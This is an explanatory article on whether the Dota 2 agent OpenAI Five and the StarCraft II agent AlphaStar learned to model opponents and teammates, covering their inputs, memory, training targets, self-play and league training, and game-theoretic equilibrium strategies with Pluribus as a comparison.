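# What Dota 2 and StarCraft II agents learn about opponents and teammates

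## The two games, and what it means to model another player

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learned to play competitive video games. OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, and DeepMind built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, which is usually played one-on-one. In 2019 both systems beat people at or near the top of the human rankings. Both games hide much of the map from each player, and what happens there depends on other people. Good human players therefore try to work out where an opponent has gone, what the opponent will do next, and why. Neither developer gave its system a component for this. Whether the systems learned to do something similar in training, or won without it, is still an open question, partly because it is hard to say what counts as a "model" of another player.

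### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Dota 2 takes place on a square map with the teams' bases in opposite corners. Each base contains a building called the ancient, and a team wins by destroying the other team's. Every player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Three main paths, called lanes, run between the bases, and defensive towers stand along them. Weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, constantly walk down the lanes, and heroes kill them for gold and buy equipment with it. A game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), the paper in which OpenAI described its system, reports that this amounts to roughly 20,000 decision steps, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess.

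A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, and the fog of war hides the rest. Teammates share their vision, so the five players on a side have nearly the same information. Berner and colleagues list this partial view among the main difficulties of the game, and they write that strong play requires inference from incomplete data and "modeling the opponent's behavior". This claim is about Dota 2 and doesn't establish whether their agent models its opponents.

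StarCraft II has no heroes and, in its standard competitive form, no teammates. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe how each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which differ in their units and buildings, and starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on more buildings, an army and new technology. A player who loses every building loses the game, which typically lasts about ten minutes. The fog covers the opponent's base, so a player has to send units to scout it, and a worker gathers no resources while scouting.

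Scouting matters because strategies in StarCraft II counter one another in a cycle. In a simplified case, an immediate attack tends to beat all-out economic growth, growth tends to beat heavy early defence, and heavy early defence tends to beat the immediate attack. A player can therefore benefit from finding out what the opponent is building, or can instead use a mixture of plans that no single reply defeats, which doesn't require learning anything about the opponent.

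### How the agents learn

Each system is built around a policy, a neural network that turns the agent's observations so far into probabilities over actions. In symbols, the policy is π(a | o₁, …, oₜ), the probability of action a given all observations up to the present time t. The agent draws an action from these probabilities, the game advances, and the network receives the next observation.

Both networks are recurrent, because rereading thousands of past observations at every step would be impractical. Each contains an LSTM (long short-term memory), a component that carries a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from one step to the next and updates it as observations arrive. If an agent has learned something about its opponent's habits in the first five minutes of a game, the hidden state would have to contain that knowledge, apart from any traces still visible in the game.

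The developers trained the policies by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. AlphaStar's main reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. OpenAI Five also received smaller rewards and penalties for events during the game, such as collecting resources or losing a hero. Since the result of a game may come thousands of actions after the move that decided it, both systems also learn a value function, an output that estimates future reward from the present situation. If the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.5 after a move, the training procedure treats the move as better than expected and makes it more probable in similar positions. A value function can therefore give a low estimate for a dangerous situation without representing which player is causing the danger.

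The agents trained mostly against other copies of themselves. OpenAI Five learned by self-play, with the latest policy playing itself in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%. A replica of the same network controlled each of the five heroes, so its teammates were copies too. AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games and then went through league training, in which main agents play against a growing population of past and present agents. Some members of that population are exploiters, trained to find strategies that beat particular others. DeepMind used a league because an agent that plays only against its latest self can go round the circles described above indefinitely without getting stronger overall. Both schemes reward the policy for winning, or for things that usually help with winning, but not for predicting another player correctly.

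### The matches of 2019

On 13 April 2019 in San Francisco, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match. TechCentral reported that the system had lost its previous public match against humans. According to OpenAI (2019), both OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had until then beaten good professionals in private but lost their live professional matches. The match against OG used a restricted version of Dota 2, with only the 17 of 117 heroes that OpenAI Five supported and without a few items that let one player control several units.

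A few days later OpenAI let the public play against the system online. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%), but 3,140 of those wins were games that the human players abandoned, apparently mostly because they were losing.

DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, the official matchmaking service for StarCraft II, with a separate agent for each race. The final versions reached ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, which placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked players and in Grandmaster, the highest league. It played under anonymous accounts and had no information about who its opponents were. Vinyals and colleagues point out that such games do not directly measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against people who played it repeatedly to find its weaknesses. The ratings are also limited as evidence about opponent modelling, because AlphaStar could learn about a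 particular opponent, and use what it learned, only within a single short game.

### Four levels of modelling

Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey of the field, give a broad definition. A model of another agent is a function that takes some part of the interaction so far and returns a prediction about that agent. The prediction may concern its next actions, the class of behaviour it belongs to ("aggressive", say), its goals and plans, or its beliefs. These are very different achievements, and it helps to separate them, with the plain estimation of hidden facts added at the bottom:

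- Level 1 estimates hidden facts, such as where an unseen unit is.
- Level 2 predicts behaviour, meaning what another player will do next.
- Level 3 infers goals and intentions. An intention here is a course of action that another player is pursuing and has not yet carried out.
- Level 4 represents what another player believes, including what that player believes about the one doing the modelling.

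A common situation in Dota 2 shows the difference. A Blue hero stands alone near a Blue tower, facing a Red hero in the same lane. The Red hero walks into the trees, out of Blue's sight. The numbers below are invented.

At level 1, Blue's player estimates where the Red hero is. From experience, the player gives a 50% chance that it has gone back to base, 30% that it is crossing the river towards another lane, and 20% that it is waiting in the trees. Blue has a ward at the river, an object that gives vision of the area around it, and the ward would reveal a crossing hero two times out of three. Ten seconds pass and the ward shows nothing, so the weight on the river falls by two thirds, from 0.3 to 0.1. The three weights now add up to 0.8, and dividing each by that total gives 62.5% for the base, 12.5% for the river and 25% for the trees. The hero is now more likely to be in the trees, so the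 danger nearby has grown even though Blue has seen nothing new.

Level 2 is predicting what the Red hero will do next. Suppose heroes who wait in the trees attack within ten seconds four times out of five, and the other two places are too far away for an attack in that time. The chance of an attack is then 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. Level 2 overlaps with level 1, since Blue's starting percentages came from how players tend to behave. *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* (2018), a study of an earlier StarCraft game, likewise notes that in its own task, estimating the hidden part of the game requires estimating how it has changed since it was last seen, so estimating the present and predicting the future are closely related.

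What is the Red player trying to achieve? An attack could be an attempt to kill the Blue hero, or an attempt to drive it off so that Red can destroy the tower. For the next ten seconds the two look alike. They come apart if the Blue hero leaves, because a player who wants the kill will give chase or look for another victim, while a player who wants the tower will stay and hit the tower. Level 3 therefore supports predictions about situations that have not yet arisen. With H for the history of the game, a for the opponent's action and g for its goal, the relation to level 2 is

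P(a | H) = Σ P(a | g, H) · P(g | H), summed over the possible goals g.

A system can arrive at the left-hand side through goals, as on the right, or learn it directly from many games without ever representing a goal. The word "intention" is also ambiguous. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) points to an older distinction between intending an action (to ambush the hero) and intending a state (that the tower be gone). Evidence that a player intends an action is not necessarily evidence that the player intends a state.

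Suppose a second Blue ward, which Red has not noticed, shows the Red hero among the trees. The Red player falsely believes the hiding place is secret. A Blue player who understands this can leave the Blue hero standing there as bait while teammates close in, expecting the Red hero to stay put. If the Red player had spotted the ward, the Red hero would probably leave. Blue's prediction now depends on what Red believes about Blue, which makes it level 4. In principle the nesting can continue ("I believe that you believe that I believe"), and Albrecht and Stone trace formal versions of such recursive reasoning back to the 1980s and early 1990s.

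Levels 3 and 4 together make up theory of mind, the ability to attribute goals and beliefs to others and use them to predict what they do. Researchers use the term inconsistently. Goodman and Lucas (2020), in *Does it matter how well I know what you’re thinking?*, reserve it for approaches in which the other agent is also modelling us, which is level 4. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) applies it to a network that infers a partner's intentions in the cooking game Overcooked. One of those intentions is to pick up an onion from the onion pile, which is very close to level 2. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, complains that work on machine theory of mind lacks a rigorous definition of it. The complaint seems fair, and it is a reason to establish which level a result reaches before asking whether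 it shows theory of mind.

### Why winning does not settle the question

In the example, Blue's sensible move is usually to retreat to the tower, and an observer sees the same retreat whatever the player's level. A level 1 player retreats because the Red hero may be close, a level 2 player because an attack is likely, and a level 3 player because the Red player seems to be after a kill. A level 4 player might add that Red will wait a little longer because it believes it is unseen, which leaves Blue time to walk away.

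A player could also learn to retreat without modelling the opponent. Over millions of training games, heroes that stayed forward after their opponent had been missing for some seconds died more often than heroes that fell back, so reinforcement learning made falling back more probable. The resulting habit needs only a few cues, such as the time since the player last saw each hero, which is one of OpenAI Five's inputs. The habit includes no estimate of where the Red hero is. A player with only this habit would keep retreating even against a Red player who plainly goes home every time, whereas a player with a model of that opponent would stop.

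Recordings of OpenAI Five do not by themselves resolve the ambiguity about what players intend. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) shows a hero in the games against OG escaping its attackers while a prediction of its death, read from the network's memory, falls. This tells us about the hero's danger but little about what the attackers wanted. The agent's own intentions are also hard to determine. Berner and colleagues ask whether an agent hitting a tower plans to destroy it or is merely dealing as much damage as it can in the next few seconds, and they concede that its actions often do not reveal the answer.

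Stronger play also doesn't imply a better model of the other player. Goodman and Lucas tested two planning methods in a simple war game. When the opponent was unknown and there was little time to compute, one of the methods did better with no explicit opponent model than with one that might be wrong. An agent with a high win rate could therefore be modeling other players at any of the four levels, or at none of them.

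### Three views

The robust-policy view is that these agents win with strategies that work against almost anyone, without modelling the player they face. On this view, other players are part of the agent's environment, and training has already adapted its policy to the kinds of environment it is likely to encounter.

According to the implicit-model view, agents develop a usable model of other players in their hidden state during training, although nobody built one in. Agents that anticipate others should win more often, so training that selects for winning should favour them.

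Supporters of the explicit-model view hold that an agent needs a component or training objective dedicated to modelling unfamiliar players in order to deal with them, and that self-play does not supply one. Aru and Vicente (2018) took an early, similar position in *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?*, concluding that scaling up the deep learning of the time would most likely not produce human-level theory of mind.

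The views lead to different expectations, at least in their plain forms:

| View | The network's memory | Unusual opponents | Unfamiliar teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-policy | Holds the agent's own plans, dangers and recent sightings, with little about what a given opponent wants | Play stays much the same whoever the opponent is; a weakness, once found, keeps working | Results are good only if the teammate behaves much like the copies in training |
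| Implicit-model | Holds others' coming moves and goals, in a form the policy uses | Play shifts during a game as evidence about the opponent builds up | The agent adjusts to the teammate, less well the further the teammate is from those in training |
| Explicit-model | Holds at most fragments that fit copies of the agent and fail for strangers | The agent adjusts poorly, and a dedicated part or objective would help | Coordination is poor, and the same remedy would help |

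Two techniques, probes and interventions, are relevant to the memory column. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's hidden state. If it succeeds, the hidden state contains that information, but the policy may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers need an intervention, in which they deliberately change the network's internal activity and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. The teammate column draws only on Dota 2, since AlphaStar played without teammates.

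Some findings would fit all three views. An agent with a robust policy still has to keep track of enemies it saw a moment ago, so a probe could recover the position of an unseen hero under any of them. The same goes for many short-range predictions at level 2, which can be by-products of judging how dangerous a position is. It would count against the robust-policy view if the agent's memory distinguished between opponents who look the same on the map but have different goals, and if its play depended on that distinction. It would count against the explicit-model view if this also held for opponents quite unlike any the agent met in training.

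## What the agents see, remember and are trained to predict

An agent can model an opponent only from the evidence it receives. OpenAI gave OpenAI Five a lot of information about enemies that have gone out of sight. DeepMind gave AlphaStar less, so AlphaStar has to rely more on its memory.

### What OpenAI Five receives

OpenAI Five receives the state of the game as data instead of looking at a screen. Every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second, a program converts that state into about 16,000 numbers and category labels, all of which Berner and colleagues list. Most describe individual units, and there are slots for 189 of these: the heroes, creeps, buildings, wards and item-carrying couriers of both teams, plus some neutral creatures. Each slot includes the unit's position, the direction it faces, its health over the last 16 steps and its speed. Heroes have further entries for their level,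 abilities and items.

A creep that walks into the fog of war drops out of this input. For an enemy hero, the program instead keeps repeating the last observation, and adds a flag for whether the hero is in sight and a timer for how long it has been gone. Ten seconds after the Red hero in the earlier example walks into the trees, Blue's network would still receive the hero's position at the edge of the trees, the health and items it had there, and a timer reading ten seconds.

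Any sighting by a teammate or a ward resets the timer and updates the position, so a reading of ten seconds means that nobody on the team has seen the hero in that time. The Blue player in the example thought the hero was less likely to be crossing the river because the ward there showed nothing. OpenAI Five could learn to make the same adjustment from its current input alone, as long as the ward had been there for the full ten seconds. It needs memory for things the current input leaves out, such as the route the hero took in the minute before it vanished, or how often it has ambushed someone in this game.

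Some other inferences are level 1 estimates made by rules that programmers wrote. The rules estimate how long ago a unit last attacked, whether it is attacking the agent's own hero, and which ability levels an enemy hero has unlocked. Roshan, a powerful neutral creature, returns some time after a team kills it. The input also includes the earliest and latest times at which Roshan could reappear, with separate flags for "definitely alive" and "definitely dead".

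The developers also revised the inputs during training. According to their change log, they removed what they call "cheating" observations in August 2018 and improved the observation of "stale" enemy heroes that November. Engineering therefore partly explains how the agent that beat OG handled missing heroes.

### What AlphaStar receives

AlphaStar's main input is a list of up to 512 entities, along with a coarse map of 128 by 128 squares and a few statistics such as the time and the agent's own resources. According to Vinyals and colleagues, an enemy unit disappears from the list when the agent's own units can no longer see it through the fog, and the input keeps no last known position or timer for it. But enemy buildings stay in the list as snapshots, which show them as they were when the agent last saw them.

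Suppose a scout finds eight enemy soldiers and a building that produces aircraft, and the enemy then kills the scout. The soldiers vanish from AlphaStar's input at once, but a snapshot of the building remains. If AlphaStar prepares two minutes later for an attack by about eight soldiers, the number has to come from its memory, but it could prepare for aircraft using the snapshot alone.

A second restriction comes from the camera, a movable window that covers only part of the map. When an enemy unit is within sight of the agent's army but outside the camera, the list shows its owner, its position and whether it is a snapshot, but not what kind of unit it is. Blizzard, the maker of StarCraft, simplified this when it told players that AlphaStar receives nothing about its opponent from outside the camera. AlphaStar moves the camera and sends out scouts itself, so what it sees depends partly on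 where it has learned to look. It also chooses when to look again, on average after 370 milliseconds and occasionally after several seconds. The camera makes the game harder. In a test, agents trained only by imitation won 87% of games against the strongest standard computer opponent with the camera and 96% without it.

AlphaStar's interface supplies some facts that a human would have to remember or work out, such as a visible enemy unit's armour upgrades, the time until it can attack again, and the presence of units hidden behind others on the screen.

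| What the agent may need to know | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Where an enemy was last seen | Supplied for heroes, with a timer | Supplied for buildings; the agent has to remember mobile units |
| Where a hidden enemy is now | Left to learning | Left to learning |
| How far an enemy has advanced | Visible or last-seen items and level; rules estimate ability levels | Upgrades supplied when a human would know them; the agent has to infer the rest |
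| What an enemy will do next, and why | Left to learning | Left to learning |

*Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an agent with a separate module for estimating where hidden enemies are. The agent trained by self-play without fog of war, and relied on this scouting module to play with fog. The module sent flying units to fixed places on the map, kept a running average of the enemy's unit counts, and used a small neural network to estimate the probability of an enemy unit at each point. Researchers can read these estimates directly. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar have no comparable output, so if they make such estimates, these are somewhere in the networks' hidden state.

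### How a short training window can produce a long memory

OpenAI Five's memory is a single LSTM layer of 4,096 units, which holds 84% of the network's roughly 159 million parameters. Vinyals and colleagues describe AlphaStar's as a deep LSTM, meaning it has several layers. Both networks have to learn what to put in their hidden state.

The network learns this from errors. When an output is wrong, the training procedure traces the error back through the preceding steps and adjusts how the network stored information at each one. Tracing errors through a whole game would take far too much computation, so OpenAI stopped after 16 steps, which Raiman and colleagues give as 2.1 seconds of play. A minute of play is about 450 steps, or 28 times that limit. If a hero disappears and attacks a minute later, the error from the attack cannot travel directly back to when the hero was last in view.

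The value function provides a way round this. OpenAI set it to look a long way ahead. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ = 1 − 1/6300, so a reward one minute away still counts for about 93% of its size. Berner and colleagues summarise the effect as a horizon,

H = T / (1 − γ),

where T is the length of a step in seconds. With T = 0.133 this comes to about 840 seconds, or 14 minutes.

The system also learns before a game ends. It trains on slices of about 34 seconds, and when a slice ends before the outcome is known, it uses the network's own estimate at that point in place of the results still to come. Training therefore moves earlier estimates towards later ones. Suppose that heroes who leave a lane in a certain direction often attack about a minute later. The value function first learns to give a low estimate just before the attack. It then learns to give a low estimate some seconds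 earlier, if the input or memory contains anything that helps to predict the drop. Over many games, the drop moves back towards the moment when the hero left. Once it gets there, the hero's direction helps to predict the value within the same two-second window in which the network sees it, so training favours storing the direction. Training also favours keeping it, because a hidden state that still contains the direction gives better estimates in every later window.

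This also suggests that the network will often have trouble retaining information about how a particular opponent behaves. The chain works only if the information improves the estimates at every step, but an opponent's habit often matters only when a particular situation comes up again. Until then, knowing the habit may barely change the estimates, so the pressure to retain it would be weak.

To test whether looking further ahead helps, Berner and colleagues at OpenAI took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with longer horizons. Its win rate against the original agent rose, with diminishing returns, up to horizons of 6 to 12 minutes. They conclude that training could connect actions to rewards that far in the future. The experiment did not measure how long the agent remembered an enemy, but probes on the LSTM could.

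In OpenAI Five, the policy and the value function use the same hidden state. Anything the network stores to improve its value estimate is therefore also available for choosing actions.

### The value function that sees both sides

During training, AlphaStar's value function receives the opponent's observations as well as the agent's own, while OpenAI Five's does not. DeepMind (2019) had already mentioned a "centralised value baseline" when describing the version that played AlphaStar's first public matches. The policy never receives the opponent's observations, and AlphaStar doesn't use the value function in real matches.

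In its simplest form, the update for an action a in situation s is proportional to

(R − V) · ∇ log π(a | s),

where R is the result of the game, V is the value estimate and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change the network to make the action more probable.

An example with invented numbers shows why the opponent's observations help. Suppose that in half of all games the opponent has built a large army that the agent has not scouted. The agent wins 20% of those games and 80% of the others. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, its expected result is −0.6 in the first case and +0.6 in the second. The two cases look identical to the agent, so a value function that receives only the agent's observations estimates 0 in both. Every win then counts as 1 better than expected and every loss as 1 worse, even when the hidden army decided the game. A value function that also receives the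 opponent's observations can tell the cases apart and estimates −0.6 or +0.6. A win against an opponent without the hidden army then counts as only 0.4 better than expected. The variance of the difference between result and estimate falls from 1 to 0.64, and more of what remains is due to the agent's own choices.

The extra information does not bias the policy towards actions that would require seeing through the fog. The policy picks its action without access to the opponent's observations, so for any fixed estimate V the contributions of the different actions cancel out on average:

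Σ π(a | s) · V · ∇ log π(a | s) = V · ∇ Σ π(a | s) = V · ∇ 1 = 0, summed over the actions a.

AlphaStar's real updates are more complicated, but they keep the subtraction of an estimate from an outcome.

Vinyals and colleagues trained agents with and without the opponent's information. The average win rate was 82% with it and 22% without it. In the same group of experiments, removing two other improvements to the learning method together lowered the win rate from 82% to 49%.

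The setup was much simpler than full league training. The agents played only Protoss against Protoss, on one map, for a limited number of training steps. Their opponents were ten agents that no longer learned, taken from among the first exploiters that an earlier league had produced. The experiment shows that, with a fixed amount of training, the feature can decide whether an agent learns to beat a known set of opponents or mostly loses to them. Because the setup was so much simpler, it doesn't show how much weaker the final AlphaStar would have been without the feature.

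During play, both agents had the same kind of input, and neither could see into the fog. The gap between 82% and 22% therefore reflects what their policies had learned, and does not measure the benefit of knowing what the opponent is doing. The better training signal may have helped the policy learn subtle links between what it could see and what the opponent was hiding, which would amount to some implicit modelling. It may equally have taught the policy safer habits more quickly, and a win rate cannot distinguish between these two effects.

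AlphaStar's value function can read the enemy's position from its input, which may reduce the agent's need to model the opponent. OpenAI Five's value function has to estimate the danger from hidden enemies using the same memory as the policy, so training it encourages the network to keep track of them. In AlphaStar, most of the pressure to remember and infer has to come from training the policy itself. Berner and colleagues nonetheless call AlphaStar's method a promising direction for Dota 2.

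### What the training rewards

The agents could have learned to model other players through a training target that rewards correct predictions about them. The table lists both systems' training targets, except for a routine penalty on large weights in AlphaStar's imitation stage.

| System | Target | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Policy update | The agent's own actions, judged by reward |
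| OpenAI Five | Value function | The agent's future reward |
| OpenAI Five | Entropy bonus | Variety in the agent's own actions |
| OpenAI Five | Win probability | The result of the game |
| OpenAI Five | Wealth rank | Where the hero will rank within its team at the end |
| OpenAI Five | Enemy buildings | Whether the hero will soon help destroy a given building |
| AlphaStar | Imitation of replays | The next action of the player whose view the network receives |
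| AlphaStar | Policy updates | The agent's own actions, judged by the result and by the strategy rewards below |
| AlphaStar | Value functions | The result and the strategy rewards |
| AlphaStar | Strategy rewards | How closely the agent follows a sampled human strategy |
| AlphaStar | Penalty for leaving the imitation policy | The agent's own action probabilities |
| AlphaStar | Entropy bonus | Variety in the agent's own actions |

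Neither system trains its policy to predict what an opponent or a teammate will do. OpenAI Five does predict wealth rank, which depends on teammates, and the fall of enemy buildings, which depends on whether the enemy defends them. But OpenAI blocked the errors of these two predictions from reaching the LSTM, so they did not influence what the agent remembered. The errors of the win prediction did reach the LSTM, with a very small weight. Raiman and colleagues also trained small networks to predict from the agent's hidden state when the enemy team would destroy a building, but these probes were not part of the agent's own training.

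The value functions come closest to being trained to predict something about other players. OpenAI subtracts the enemy heroes' average reward, which includes rewards for gold and the health of buildings, from each hero's reward, so OpenAI Five's value function has to predict how well the other team will do. AlphaStar's has to predict who will win. Both depend on the opponent's behaviour, so a network that could anticipate it would make better estimates. But each prediction is a single number that combines everything that might happen over many minutes. A planned ambush and a planned attack on a tower may lower that number by the same amount, in which case training on it does not push the network to distinguish the two intentions.

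### Learning from human replays

AlphaStar's imitation stage is the only part of either system's training in which a network learns to predict what people do. DeepMind used 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% of the rankings. At each step the network received what the player had seen so far and learned to predict that player's next action. DeepMind then refined it on 16,000 games won by very strong players. An agent with only this training ranked above 84% of human players. The human data remained important in later training. In simplified experiments, agents that started from scratch reached a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for agents that used human data throughout.

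The network predicts the moves of the player whose seat it occupies, so the task is not opponent modelling. It could still teach the network something about opponents, because human players respond to what they believe their opponents are doing. Suppose a player scouts the place where an enemy would normally have built a second base by now, and finds it empty. An experienced player may conclude that the enemy has spent the money on an early attack, and build defences. To predict the defences, the network has to pick up on the missing base. It might represent the coming attack, which would be useful because many different clues point to the same attack and call for the same defence. Or it might learn a separate association between each clue and the response. Representing the attack is at least level 2, while learning separate associations doesn't require a model of the opponent. Imitation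 rewards both equally as long as they predict the same moves.

Imitation could also help because a network that has learned what people do in a given position has, in a sense, learned what an opponent would do there. People often predict others by asking what they themselves would do in the same situation. This would be difficult for AlphaStar. DeepMind trained a separate network for each race, so the Protoss network learned the moves of Protoss players and never those of Zerg players. Even against another Protoss player, the network would need to reconstruct what the opponent can see and then work out its own response to that view. The architecture has no component designed to do this, although a large enough LSTM might learn a rough version.

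DeepMind's use of the replays may also have made scouting less informative for the network. From each replay, DeepMind extracted a strategy statistic, z, which records the player's build order (the first 20 units and buildings constructed) and which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared over the game. The network received z as an extra input during imitation training, except in 10% of cases, when DeepMind withheld it by setting it to zero.

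Because z summarises the player's whole game, it includes decisions the player had not yet made when the network was predicting. If a player saw enemy aircraft after six minutes and switched to anti-aircraft units, z already included those units at the first minute. The network could then predict the switch partly from z, so it had less need to learn that seeing aircraft caused it. The cases without z would partly counteract this. Vinyals and colleagues do not report testing how strongly either version of the network responded to scouting.

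During reinforcement learning, DeepMind used z to keep AlphaStar's play varied. It sampled a human strategy and gave the main agents extra reward for following it, with each type of extra reward switched on 25% of the time. This encouraged the agents to follow the sampled plan even when scouting suggested a different one, though they still had to win. Adding z raised the rating in the simplified experiments from 1,400 to 1,540, so the benefit of variety seems to have outweighed any loss of flexibility. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that in the games on Battle.net, the network received no particular opening to follow. It had to choose its own plan, and whether it revised that plan after scouting depended on its learned policy.

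## The view that robust strategies make a model of the opponent unnecessary

According to the robust-policy view, a player whose strategy never loses on average to anyone does not need to know who the opponent is. Mathematicians have proved that such strategies exist for a large class of games, and both OpenAI and DeepMind drew on this theory when choosing their agents' training opponents.

### Strategies that no opponent can beat

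The proof covers two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. StarCraft II fits this description if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by switching to a different strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is also safe against every opponent. Let u(x, y) be the average payoff to a player who uses strategy x against an opponent who uses y. If the rules favour neither side, an equilibrium strategy x* satisfies

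u(x*, y) ≥ 0 for every strategy y.

This includes opponents who know x* exactly, as long as they cannot predict its random choices.

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability. If a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, this strategy averages 0 against an opponent who always throws rock, because it wins a third of the rounds with paper, loses a third with scissors and draws a third with rock. It also averages 0 against paper and against scissors, and therefore against any mixture of the three.

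The equilibrium player is safe but can't exploit a predictable opponent. Against someone who always throws rock, it still expects 0 points from 100 rounds, while a player who always throws paper gets 100. If the opponent throws rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, always throwing paper earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round, or 25 over 100 rounds. To earn these points, the player needs a level 2 model to predict what this opponent will throw. It also gives up its protection, because an opponent who switches to scissors now wins every round. A compromise is to throw paper in half the rounds and play the equilibrium in the rest, which earns an average of 0.5 points a round against constant rock and loses 0.5 a round against constant scissors.

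Brown and Sandholm (2019) discuss this trade-off in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* and add a practical objection to exploiting opponents. Outside small games, the techniques known at the time required observing an opponent for far longer than a skilled human needs to. They also point out that the programs that had reached superhuman level in checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker were all designed to approximate an equilibrium, not to find an opponent's weaknesses.

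An equilibrium strategy can do better than draw on average in games where players make outright mistakes. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth throw, "feather", which loses to the other three. The equilibrium would stay the same, since nobody has a reason to throw feather. An opponent who throws it 10% of the time loses an average of 0.1 points a round to the equilibrium player. The equilibrium player doesn't need to notice the mistake to benefit from it. Dota 2 and StarCraft II offer many ways to play badly, so a sound strategy could win most games there without adapting to its opponents.

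Agents may also lose less by ignoring an opponent's habits in these games than in rock-paper-scissors or poker, where winnings accumulate round by round. A game of Dota 2 is either won or lost, and OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its public games, so even a perfect model of each opponent could have raised its win rate by at most 0.6 percentage points. A model could help more against professionals, who come closer to winning, although they are probably also harder to exploit.

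### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm's program, Pluribus, plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker. It first computed a strategy for the whole game, the "blueprint", by playing against copies of itself for eight days without data from human games. During a match, it searches for a better strategy for its current situation. It has no information about who its opponents are and does not use their past behaviour to adjust to them individually.

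In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. Five professionals from a pool of 13 played each day. Every participant kept the same alias, so the professionals could study one another's tendencies and those of Pluribus. Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, or about one every 21 hands, which Brown and Sandholm consider very high at this level. A big blind is a compulsory bet at the start of a hand. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and the copies won an average of 0.032 big blinds per hand.

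The standard errors are 25 and 15 thousandths, so the size of the advantage is quite uncertain, even after a statistical correction that removes much of the luck. It is more certain that Pluribus at least matched elite players who could adapt to it while it did not adapt to them. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* quotes Brown's stronger claim that Pluribus wins even when professionals have time to observe its strategy and adapt.

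Brown and Sandholm stress that the guarantee for equilibrium strategies does not extend to games with six players. Pluribus therefore succeeded without that guarantee. This makes Pluribus a useful precedent for OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, whose training doesn't come with a guarantee either.

### Learning from past opponents

Dota 2 and StarCraft II are far too large for anyone to compute an equilibrium directly, so the agents' developers could only hope to approach one by training against suitable opponents.

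As noted earlier, an agent that plays only its latest self can go round in circles, in rock-paper-scissors from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, avoids this by having each new policy respond to an even mixture of all the previous ones. Starting again from rock, the first answer is paper. Against a mixture of half rock and half paper, paper is still the best answer. Against one part rock and two parts paper, paper and scissors do equally well. If the learner switches whenever there is a tie, the first ten policies are

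rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock, paper.

They contain four rocks, three papers and three scissors, already close to a third each. In two-player zero-sum games, this mixture of past policies converges to an equilibrium.

The guarantee applies to the mixture. Each policy in the example is a single throw, which anyone who recognises it can beat. This matters for OpenAI Five because Berner and colleagues describe their method as similar in spirit to fictitious play, but they used the latest policy instead of an average. DeepMind followed the theory more closely in its first public matches, where it drew the agents that faced professionals from an equilibrium mixture over its league. On Battle.net, however, it used a single agent for each race.

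*What Can Game Theory Tell Us about an AI ‘Theory of Mind’?* (Harré, 2022) cites work that ranks learning rules by the depth of reasoning about other players that each involves, with plain reinforcement learning at the bottom and fictitious play one step above it. A person who uses fictitious play keeps a record of what the opponent has done and responds to it, which is a simple level 2 model of the opponent. In the training of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, the corresponding record is a library of saved agents, which the training system keeps. A trained agent enters a match with only a policy that did well against that library.

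### How OpenAI Five's past versions became opponents

OpenAI used past versions in 20% of training games to prevent what Berner and colleagues call "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to play against a variety of opponents because a narrow set of strategies is enough to beat its latest self. Each past version i has a quality score q_i, and the system chooses it with probability

p_i = exp(q_i) / Σ exp(q_j), summed over all N past versions j.

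Every ten training iterations, a copy of the current agent joins the pool with a score equal to the highest already there. When a past version wins a game, the scores stay as they are. When the current agent wins, the system lowers the loser's score:

q_i ← q_i − η/(N p_i), with η = 0.01.

Dividing by p_i compensates for the fact that the system chooses some versions more often than others. If the current agent has a probability w_i of beating version i, the expected change in that version's score per game against the pool is

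p_i · w_i · (−η/(N p_i)) = −η w_i / N.

A version's score therefore falls faster the easier it is to beat, regardless of how often it plays. In a hypothetical pool of 100 versions that stays fixed for 100,000 games, the score of a version that the agent beats 90% of the time would fall by about 9, and the score of one it beats half the time would fall by about 5. If the two started with equal scores, the system would end up choosing the harder version about 55 (e⁴) times as often as the easier one.

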